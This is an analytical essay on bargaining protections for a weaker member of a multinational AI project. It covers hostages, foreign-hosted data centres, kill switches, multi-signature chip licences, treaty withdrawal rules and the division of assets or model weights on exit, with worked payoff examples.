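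A data centre is closer to collateral than to a hostage, because whoever seizes it may be able to use it. If A held one of B's data centres, it could falsely accuse B of a breach, seize the site and leave the project. A would then have the site plus the 5 it could get on its own, which would be better than its agreed 40 if the site was worth more than 35 to A. A could benefit from threatening seizure even if the site was worth much less to it. It would gain from reopening the terms if the site's value to A and its value to B added up to more than 25.

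On the other hand, a hostage that is worthless to A won't compensate A if B breaks its promise. Raub reports that in experiments, compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. In the running example, a possible compromise is a hostage worth 15 to B and 5 to A, which would deter B if B was sure to lose it. If B reopened the terms anyway, A would have 32.5, more than it could have made alone. The hostage would still be too small to give A a reason to reopen the terms.

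These calculations assume that A knows what the hostage is worth to B. In the 12th century, King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal hostage to make the boy's father keep a promise. According to Friedman's *The Hostage Problem*, Stephen overestimated the boy's value to his father, and then did not carry out his threat. Russia kept roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in countries that froze them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The reserves had not deterred the invasion, perhaps because Russia did not expect to lose them.

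The holder can also exploit this uncertainty. Shastitko (2022), in *Credible Commitments in Contract Relations*, pointed out that a party may exaggerate its distrust to get a more valuable hostage. B could hardly tell whether A's distrust was real or a bargaining tactic.

### Exposing oneself in steps

Members can post their hostages gradually. *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2013) describes an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Players could increase how much a punishment by the other player would hurt them. In one version, each player chose this level of vulnerability without conditions. In another, they raised it in small steps and could stop if the other player didn't follow.

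The players learned to cooperate only when they could make themselves vulnerable in one of these ways. Those who wanted to cooperate accepted more vulnerability, and cooperated more, when they could become vulnerable gradually. Earlier experiments in *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) also supported a hostage model's predictions, though students in a laboratory risk much less than governments do.

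Two members could follow the gradual method by each building a small data centre in the other's country, then a larger one. This has an advantage over dismantling in steps, because the data centres remain as hostages after the last one is built, whereas A has nothing left to withhold after the last step of dismantling.

### Data centres on each other's soil

Equal hostages may not help A. Suppose each member builds a data centre in the other's country, worth 20 to its owner, and each would close the one it hosts if talks failed. A's disagreement payoff falls from 5 to −15 and B's from 50 to 30. In a renegotiation A still gets (100 − 15 − 30)/2 = 27.5, because equal losses leave the split unchanged. To restore the original terms, B would have to put 25 more at risk than A, the amount A gave up by dismantling.

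Equal hostages work better if only the member that breaks the agreement loses one. This requires an arbitrator whose ruling both members will obey. Otherwise, if B loses its site, it may respond by closing A's.

Moving the project's own computers achieves more. If B moves machines worth 12.5 from its territory to A's, A can use them in a dispute and B can't. A's disagreement payoff rises to 17.5 and B's falls to 37.5, so A gets 40 in a renegotiation. Here it helps that A values the machines, because they replace some of the capability it gave up. Both members would need copies of the weights, and B would have to accept that A could seize the machines.

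The members could avoid that risk by putting the machines in a third country. Neither could then seize them easily, but A would gain no fallback, so B would have to move machines worth 25 to it out of its territory to have the same effect. The third country might also ask for a share once the data centre was running, as small countries have done with American military bases. Spreading the machines across several countries would reduce this danger, since the members could shift work away from any host that asked for too much, but it would probably slow training.

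### Atomic plants and strategic balance

American officials considered dispersing a dangerous technology in this way in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, prepared that March by consultants to a State Department committee, proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, while countries would be free to pursue safer uses. The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could stop governments from turning their atomic programmes into weapons programmes.

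The authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would know that other countries had similar plants within reach and would take the seizure as a warning to act. The consultants relied on this balance more than on punishment. Baruch added penalties when he revised their plan a few months later.

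A member in A's position would benefit from such a balance because it would never be left with nothing. But in 1946 all the working plants were in the United States, and the balance would have begun only after the authority had built others abroad. Members of an AI project would also lack this balance at first if they started with the host's existing data centres.

Seizing a data centre would also give the other parties less warning than seizing a reactor. A government that took over a reactor would still have needed time to turn its output into bombs, but a data centre with a trained model already loaded could be useful to a new owner almost at once. If the project had five equal sites and one host seized its own, the others would still have four fifths of the computing, but they would need to agree quickly on how to use it.

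### Kill switches

Members could also make sure that nobody can use the shared AI after a takeover. MacAskill's summary of his plan includes kill switches for the leaders of all the founders. With one, a weak member could stop the host from using an AI it had seized, without holding any territory or machines.

A shutdown switch helps A only if using it would hurt B more than A. Suppose A's economy also depends on the shared AI, so that a shutdown would lower A's disagreement payoff by 10 and B's by 25. If B believed A's threat to shut it down, A would get (100 − 5 − 25)/2 = 35 in a renegotiation.

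B may not believe A's threat to stop the machines, because A would be harming itself after the talks had failed. A smaller threat is easier to believe, so the agreement might allow A to stop a tenth of the machines at first, and more if the dispute continued. Alternatively, the machines could stop automatically unless the members renewed their approval. A would then carry out its threat by doing nothing, though it would still lose the use of the AI.

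### Chips that need several members' approval

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a built-in security processor. The processor could prove to other countries how a chip had been used, or stop the chip from running computations that broke agreed rules. It could also require a signed operating licence, in which case the number of members who must sign would determine how easily members could stop the chips.

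Suppose nine founders vote on each renewal, and each has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a domestic political crisis.

| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a stop at each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | One | 37% |
| Any seven | Three | 0.8% |
| Any five | Five | 0.003% |
| Any one | Nine | Almost zero |

If all nine must approve, A alone can stop B's chips, but so can any other founder that wants a better deal for itself. If one approval is enough, B can approve its own chips and A has no protection. Requiring seven approvals would let A stop the chips if it could persuade two others. A stop would be more likely if the same crisis affected several founders at once.

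Aarne and Petrie suggested that a licence from any one of a set of major states should be enough to use a chip, so that nobody could lose the use of their chips unless all those states agreed. This protects users against abuse of the system, but not a member whose host is itself one of the major states.

Aarne and Petrie proposed a different procedure for changing the rules built into the chips. A small group of major states or blocs would all have to sign each change, and smaller countries could share one signature as a bloc. Each set of rules would expire after a few months so that everyone had to adopt the latest version. If the signatories couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single signatory could make demands by withholding its signature. With three signatories, however, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. They noted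 that some people might welcome this power if a group used it to demand more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

A supermajority of all members could replace the small group of signatories, but members without enough votes to block a change would then be at risk. The supermajority could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country until that country shared its technology.

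A less drastic fallback would make a refusal less powerful. Expired chips could keep running models that the members had already approved as safe, but not train new ones. Suppose that in a dispute B could make 35 with those models and A could make 15. A would get (100 + 15 − 35)/2 = 40 in a renegotiation, and a refusal would not leave anyone's economy without AI. Aarne and Petrie thought such a fallback would be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

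They also considered limits on future rules. One would ban any rule that favoured or harmed a particular state. This is close to what A would want, but they doubted that anyone could define it precisely enough for a chip to apply. A simpler limit would only allow rules to be loosened. That would protect A from new restrictions on its use of AI, but not from members who wanted to remove a safety rule.

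### When an agreement about chips is stable

Aarne and Petrie modelled two rival states that have agreed to develop AI under shared rules. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and if one breaks it, the other will do the same as soon as it finds out. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race that follows a breach is worth U. Losing the race is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe, which has probability r. If the state that breaks the agreement first has a probability p of winning, it does better by keeping the agreement when

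U × (1 − r) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first party to break it would have less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie thought 10% was reasonable partly because the median respondent in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more, even allowing for possible cooperation between states.

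If the risk is high enough, no state should break the agreement, even if it is certain to win. The threshold that follows from the inequality is 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie printed it as 1/U, which would be two thirds, so their agreement is stable in more cases than their printed formula implies.

The model also makes agreements look too stable by assuming that losing to a human rival is worth nothing to a state. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

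The same inequality applies to a leading state's decision whether to join. With an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The other state could persuade it by offering terms worth at least 1.08. That state might still come to find those terms a bad bargain if its own chances of winning later declined.

In the model, mutual fear of a race protects A less once A has dismantled its programme and can no longer compete. If that gave B a 95% chance of winning, B would keep the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 30%. That risk might also be lower than in a race, because B would have no rival forcing it to hurry.

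### Checking compliance or enforcing it

Under a verification-only agreement, the chips prove what members are doing but don't stop them from doing it. If B breaks the rules, others can quickly see this and break them too, so B's head start is small and its chance of winning stays near 50%. The disadvantage is that the agreement can collapse very quickly, because everyone already has unrestricted chips. In the model, however, this could make the agreement more stable, since both sides have more to fear from a collapse.

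If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a member can't escape the rules just by quitting the agreement. A country with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give the others warning. However, if one member did escape, the others' chips would still be restricted, so that member could build a larger lead before the others caught up. Aarne and Petrie therefore expected verification-only agreements to be more stable in most cases. They made an exception for a world where a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they considered implausible at the time.

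A might reasonably prefer enforcement to verification. With verification, A would know that B had broken the rules, but B would still have its chips and could make 50 alone. Enforcement through a licence that needs A's approval would reduce that 50. Two states of similar strength have less need for this protection, since each can respond to a breach by restarting its own programme.

### Multi-sovereign deterrence

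A proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence combines shared sites with several independent ways to stop them. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few closely monitored sites. It could restrict a member's access to the best models for minor violations and cut off the member's computing for serious ones.

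The members would also have power over the organisation. A minority, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing anywhere in the system, even if the organisation objected. In extreme cases, any state with the means could attack a data centre. The sites would be far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The low threshold for a shutdown would keep a large group of members from protecting a dangerous project, and would give smaller countries real influence. Among nine equal members, three would be enough to turn the machines off. Those three could also threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the profits, so the members might want to limit the reasons for using the switch. But a majority could hardly enforce that limit after three members had turned the machines off.

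The threat of attack would give most members little protection. A country that depended on the host for its defence could not credibly threaten to bomb the host's data centres, and if the host had nuclear weapons, an attack could lead to a disaster far worse than any change in the terms. States might risk an attack to prevent one government from taking permanent control of AI, but they would not do so over a cut in A's share from 40 to 27.5, and a careful host could make many cuts of that size.

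### How hostages lose their value

A hostage that works when the members sign may not work for long. Suppose B's data centre in A's country is worth 25 to B, mostly because of its chips. If its value halves to 12.5 within a year, B will no longer lose by reopening the terms. If the project's value also doubles in that year, as in the earlier example, B's gain from reopening them rises to 27.5. B would therefore have to keep adding chips, as with a deposit in escrow, and A would need to react to the first missed delivery, while the remaining hostage was still large enough to deter B.

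Copying can reduce a hostage's value much faster. A site abroad might be worth 20 to B because it holds the best version of the shared model. Once B has copied the weights to its own data centres, it might lose only 5 by giving up the site. A would still hold the building and the machines, and might not know that B had less to lose. Hostages that B cannot copy, such as power stations or money, are safer in this respect.

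A's own exposure may grow at the same time, without A deciding to post a hostage, because its hospitals, banks and ministries may come to rely on AI that runs in B's data centres. If this lowered A's disagreement payoff from 5 to −5, A would get only 22.5 in a renegotiation. A could limit this exposure by running essential services on machines in its own country.

Finally, B can take back its hostage before it makes any demand. It might move its best chips out of A's country for "maintenance", bring its engineers home and then seize the project's computers on its own soil. Requiring A's consent for every removal of chips would make this harder.

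## Exit rights and the division of assets on withdrawal

If its other safeguards fail, A may still have the right to leave. A treaty can easily give every member that right, but once A has dismantled its programme, it gets only 5 by leaving. A's share was only 27.5 when B reopened the terms because its payoff from leaving was so low, and a legal right to leave doesn't raise that payoff. The right may help B more, because B can leave with 50 and the treaty would make its threat to do so lawful.

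A right to leave protects a member only if it has assets or AI access it can rely on afterward. A treaty can provide some of these by letting a departing member take assets with it or keep using the shared AI while it rebuilds its own capability.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, covers amendments and the exclusion of unsuitable applicants, but it has no withdrawal clause. The general law of treaties would therefore govern withdrawal. That law is set out mainly in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified but largely accepts as customary law.

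Under Article 54, a party can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Where that right exists, the default notice is 12 months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). A state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed beforehand, according to *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010). If B broke the terms and then withdrew, A would still have a claim against it, though there might be nobody to enforce the claim.

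A member of MacAskill's project could argue that an interim arrangement implies a right to leave. The others could reply that the founders set a date for permanent terms because they expected everyone to stay until then. If the others were right, the member who wanted to leave would need every other member's consent, and each could ask for something in return.

Article 62 lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when they agreed, and now face radically different obligations. According to Finke, one likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. A victim of hold-up would have a weaker case, because parties to a treaty for building AGI can hardly claim that they didn't foresee rapid progress in AI. Lawyers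 also disagree about whether the article works in practice at all.

### What other treaties allow

Exit terms vary widely, as examples from Huikuri (2023), Finke, and Scher and colleagues illustrate:

| Agreement | Notice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | None | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests |
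| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The same |
| START nuclear arms treaty | 6 months | The same |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 12 months | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 years |
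| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One member's notice ends the treaty for all |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.

States include these clauses partly as insurance. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a country is more willing to join if it can leave when other members leave or conditions change, and long notice periods reassure it that the others can't leave suddenly. But in the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit makes it best for countries to cooperate less fully from the start. For A, that could mean closing only part of its programme.

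The host is usually the member best placed to leave a joint AI project, and two existing treaties contain useful ideas for restraining it. ITER is a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. The host, the European Union, cannot withdraw from the agreement. Any other partner may withdraw after the first ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction costs. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect foreign energy investors in a country for 20 years after that country withdraws. A similar clause would preserve A's claim to its chips if B left the project, although B would still have the chips.

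### Intelsat's terms

Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971 set out in detail what a withdrawing member owed and received. A member could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason, under the clause reproduced in JAXA's *Article XVI*. Once the notice arrived, the member lost its votes and took on no new obligations, but it still had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had already authorised.

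The operating agreement attached to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) sets out the financial settlement. Intelsat owned the satellites, so a member that withdrew took none of them. It received its investment share of Intelsat's value, less what it owed. If a member held 10% of an organisation valued at $500 million, Intelsat would owe it $50 million. If Intelsat had authorised another $120 million of contracts before receiving the member's notice of withdrawal, the member would owe $12 million towards them. Intelsat could spread its payments to the member over the same period in which it repaid the remaining members' capital.

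Leaving on these terms was bearable because a former member could still use the satellites, and Intelsat charged all applicants the same rate for the same kind of use. At least one government, the Republic of China (Taiwan), did leave. It gave notice on 10 September 1976 and its withdrawal took effect three months later, according to the United Nations' text of the *Agreement* (1971). The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977.

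MacAskill's plan would also treat a former member fairly well if it stayed dependent on the project. A country that left and trained no frontier models could presumably count as a country in good standing, with a share of the profits and access to the models that the project released. It would still lose its influence and its right to buy frontier chips. If it tried to rebuild its own frontier programme without permission, it would lose all trade in AI.

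Two other Intelsat rules protected members that disliked new terms. A large enough majority could amend the operating agreement for everyone, but the change took effect only 90 days after members learned it had been approved. Leaving took about as long, so a member that gave notice at once could be out by the time the new terms applied.

The other rule covered countries that had joined under the interim agreements of 1964 but refused the permanent ones. Intelsat had three months to value each country's share and make that country an offer. If they still disagreed after a year, Intelsat had to set the money aside, and the country could ask for arbitration. MacAskill's plan would also replace interim terms with permanent ones, but his draft has no rule for a member that refuses the permanent ones.

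### Why the MIRI draft makes leaving so hard

Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI draft's exit clause mainly to prevent a race. They fear that if one country withdrew to build superintelligence, others might follow. A member could withdraw only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and only after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to make its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment permanently unusable, or send them abroad to a place the agreement's executive council had approved. Afterwards, other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

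Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent that goes as far as the requirement to disarm. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A treaty that let members prepare for a race and then leave with their chips would have the same weakness.

For a member worried about hold-up, though, the clause is harsh. The executive council can amend the agreement by consensus among its members, initially only the United States and China. Other countries can only make recommendations. An amendment would bind them at once, but leaving would take a year and they would lose their chips. If a country could make 15 during a dispute by running existing models at home, but only 3 after giving up its large clusters, nobody would believe its threat to leave once it had given them up.

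Defenders of the clause can answer that a country would do no better by staying out. The coalition would try to keep AI chips from non-members and might disrupt their AI projects, while members could keep running their existing models. This is a good reason to join, but it doesn't remove the risk of hold-up, because the coalition's leaders can demand more from members when they make conditions outside worse. A country that would get only 3 outside the agreement should join on almost any terms and, once inside, accept almost any change to them.

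A milder clause could treat withdrawing countries differently depending on whether they still accepted the training limits. Those that did could keep their chips, subject to inspection, and lose only their say in the agreement's decisions. Those that rejected the limits would have to give up their chips.

### How long the notice should be

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because a country outside the agreement might try to build frontier AI. In Finke's scenario, that country has acquired enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the new one was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because past withdrawals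 have caused so much dispute. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A notice period of four months is fairly short. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements, and four months is at the 28th percentile. A short period may suit a member that still has an AI programme, but one that has dismantled its programme would be safer with a long period, as long as it kept its full rights and could rebuild during that time.

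Suppose that the payoffs in the running example are yearly and that A needs two years to rebuild a programme worth 30. Over five years, accepting B's new terms would give A 5 × 27.5 = 137.5. With four months' notice, A would get 40 a year for the first four months, 5 a year for the next 20 months and 30 a year for the last three years. That adds up to about 112, so A should accept B's terms. With two years' notice, A would get 40 a year for two years and 30 a year for the next three, which adds up to 170, and B would have to take A's threat to leave seriously. A does better by leaving if the notice period is longer than about 13 months, or somewhat longer if A counts the cost of rebuilding.

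The calculation assumes that B, after trying to pay less, keeps paying A the full 40 during the notice period, and that the other members can't retaliate before it ends. A rule like Intelsat's, under which a withdrawing member lost its votes immediately, would be dangerous for A, because the remaining members could vote to restrict A's access while it was rebuilding. The other members might object that a long notice period would let A prepare for a race with the project's help.

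### Taking out money, chips and staff

A take-your-share exit lets a leaving member take a defined part of the project's assets, and money is the easiest asset to divide. If B must pay A 12.5 when A leaves, A gets its original 40 in a renegotiation, just as it would if B moved machines worth 12.5 to A's territory. Each unit paid adds a full unit to A's share because it makes A stronger and B weaker by the same amount.

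A fixed payment would soon be too small if the project grew. When the project's value doubled in the earlier example, A stood to lose 27.5 in a renegotiation. The payment should therefore be a proportion of the project's value when A leaves. The members would have to decide in advance whether to measure that value by what they had spent or by what the AI could earn, because the two might differ greatly.

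Under the outside-option principle, the payment has to be much larger, because A receives it only after leaving. In the earlier dispute where B kept running the shared system and A settled for 30, the payment would help A only if it exceeded 25. Money may also be a poor substitute for a share of the assets or their output. Iran eventually recovered its loan for the Eurodif plant with interest, but it got no uranium.

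Under the treaty, A could take back the chips it contributed or receive a share of the chips the project has now. If A supplied 40% of the first chips and the project's computing then grew fivefold a year, A's original chips would make up only 1.6% of the total after two years. A share of the current chips would be worth far more, but A would have to get them out of B's data centre. MacAskill's plan would make this easier by putting half of the computing on the territory of founders other than the United States. A departing founder could keep the chips it hosted, up to the size of its share, and settle the difference in money. Removing chips in the middle of a training run could cost the remaining members more than the chips were worth, so they might insist on finishing the run first.

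Staff can usually go home, but the project might try to stop them from using what they had learned. The treaty could forbid the project to enforce secrecy or non-competition rules against researchers who return to a former member. Intelsat's agreement similarly let a departing member keep any rights it had acquired that would normally outlast its membership. During their membership, members could use inventions from Intelsat's work without payment in connection with its satellites, and on fair and reasonable terms for other purposes. A should ask for a lasting licence that covers its own AI programme, since a right to use the project's methods only inside the project would be useless after A left.

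### Taking a copy of the weights

Members can't divide a model the way they divide money or chips, because a 40% share of the weights would be useless on its own. A departing member gets either a whole copy or nothing, and giving it a copy doesn't affect the copies the other members hold.

Suppose only A may leave with a copy of the current model, and this raises A's disagreement payoff from 5 to 45. In a renegotiation, A gets (100 + 45 − 50)/2 = 47.5, which is 7.5 more than its agreed share. The exit right therefore protects A from hold-up by B but allows A to hold up B.

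If both may leave with a copy, B's disagreement payoff also rises, say to 65. The two payoffs then total 110, but the project is worth only 100. No division can give both members as much as they would get by leaving, so the project breaks up.

The parties make 110 apart and 100 together, but much of the 110 comes from a model they built together. After separating, neither would have a partner for the next model, and they might race each other to build it. If they expected to separate, they would also have less reason to contribute to the shared model.

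Limiting parties that leave to an older copy reduces these problems. In the next table, a new copy adds 40 for A and 15 for B, and these amounts halve with each year of the copy's age.

| Age of the copy | A's share if only A may take one | Sum of disagreement payoffs if both may | A's share if both may |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 47.5 | 110 | None, because the project breaks up |
| One year | 37.5 | 82.5 | 33.8 |
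| Two years | 32.5 | 68.8 | 30.6 |
| Three years | 30 | 61.9 | 29.1 |

If both may take a copy, the project stays together only if the copy is more than about three and a half months old. If only A may take one, a copy about eight months old gives A almost exactly 40, so neither side gains by reopening the terms. The right age depends on how fast AI is improving, and the members would have to guess that rate when they signed.

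The host might also ignore the rule. If B kept the newest model for itself and A withdrew with a year-old one, the disagreement payoffs would be 65 for B and 25 for A. A would then get 30 in a renegotiation, no more than it could have made without joining.

### Buying a member out

One member could buy the other's share instead of dividing the assets. Many business partnerships have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. A partner that doesn't know whether it will buy or sell has a reason to name a fair price.

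A buy-sell clause lets one partner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. It can leave the business with the partner that values it less, as Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer pointed out in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987). Suppose two equal partners each know only what the business is worth to themselves, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A partner that values the business at 80 does best by naming a price of 65, because it hopes to buy cheaply. If the other partner values the business at 70, it will buy, even though the first partner values it more.

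Cramton and colleagues designed a bidding game that gives the asset to the partner that values it most whenever any method can. It always works for equal partners, but no method works if one partner owns too much. A partner that owns nearly everything expects to sell, so it has a strong reason to exaggerate the asset's value, while a partner that might either buy or sell has less reason to misstate it.

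When values are evenly spread, as in the example, the limit for two partners is 79%, so the 60–40 split between A and B is well within it. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan owned the whole project in their planned proportions, the United States would hold about 78%. That is just within the limit for nine partners, which is about 79% by Cramton and colleagues' formula.

The result also assumes that every partner can afford to buy out the others. Suppose A can raise only 18. It can't buy B's 60% if the price for the whole project is above 30, so B can name a price of 31 and A has to sell its 40% for 12.4. With the 5 it can make alone, A ends up with 17.4. A price clause meant to protect both members would then leave A with much less than the 27.5 it would get in a renegotiation.

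Unequal information is another problem. Cramton and colleagues assumed that one partner's private information doesn't affect what the asset is worth to another. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys research that drops this assumption. In that research, differences in information become a major obstacle to an efficient sale. A host that runs a model every day will know much better than A what the model can do, so A should worry that the model is less capable than it looks if the host is willing to sell, and that A would be selling too cheaply if the host is eager to buy.

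Even at a fair price, a buyout would leave one member in control of the AI, an outcome MacAskill's plan is meant to prevent. Buyouts seem better suited to ordinary data centres and power stations than to the model.

### Leaving with a copy only after a breach

The treaty could instead let A leave with a new copy only if B breaks the agreement. As long as B keeps the terms, A's disagreement payoff is 5, so A has nothing to gain by reopening them. If B breaks them, A's disagreement payoff rises to 45, and B ends up with 52.5 instead of 60. This deters B from a breach without letting A hold B up. The copy would have to be in escrow beforehand, because B would be unlikely to hand it over after a breach.

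A might accuse B falsely, since a successful claim would be worth 7.5 to A. If an arbitrator wrongly upheld one false claim in five, a fine of 2 for each failed claim would be just enough to deter A. A larger fine would protect B better, but it could discourage A from making a genuine complaint that was hard to prove.

The treaty would have to define a breach broadly, because B can harm A without breaking any rule. The European Union shut Britain out of Galileo's secure work by applying a rule that Britain had accepted. A could therefore gain the right to a copy after particular events, such as a cut in its share or vote without its consent, or the loss of its access for more than a few days. The Vienna Convention would not be enough by itself, because it generally lets a country harmed by a serious breach suspend the treaty towards the offender but gives it none of the offender's assets.

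Rules about breaches can also work against a weak member. Intelsat's assembly could expel a country for failing to meet its obligations, but only with the support of two thirds of the countries present and voting, each with one vote. The expelled country still received its financial settlement. In an AI project with votes based on equity, a few large members could find A in breach, expel it and keep its chips. A would be safer if the treaty gave it the same assets whether it withdrew or the others expelled it.
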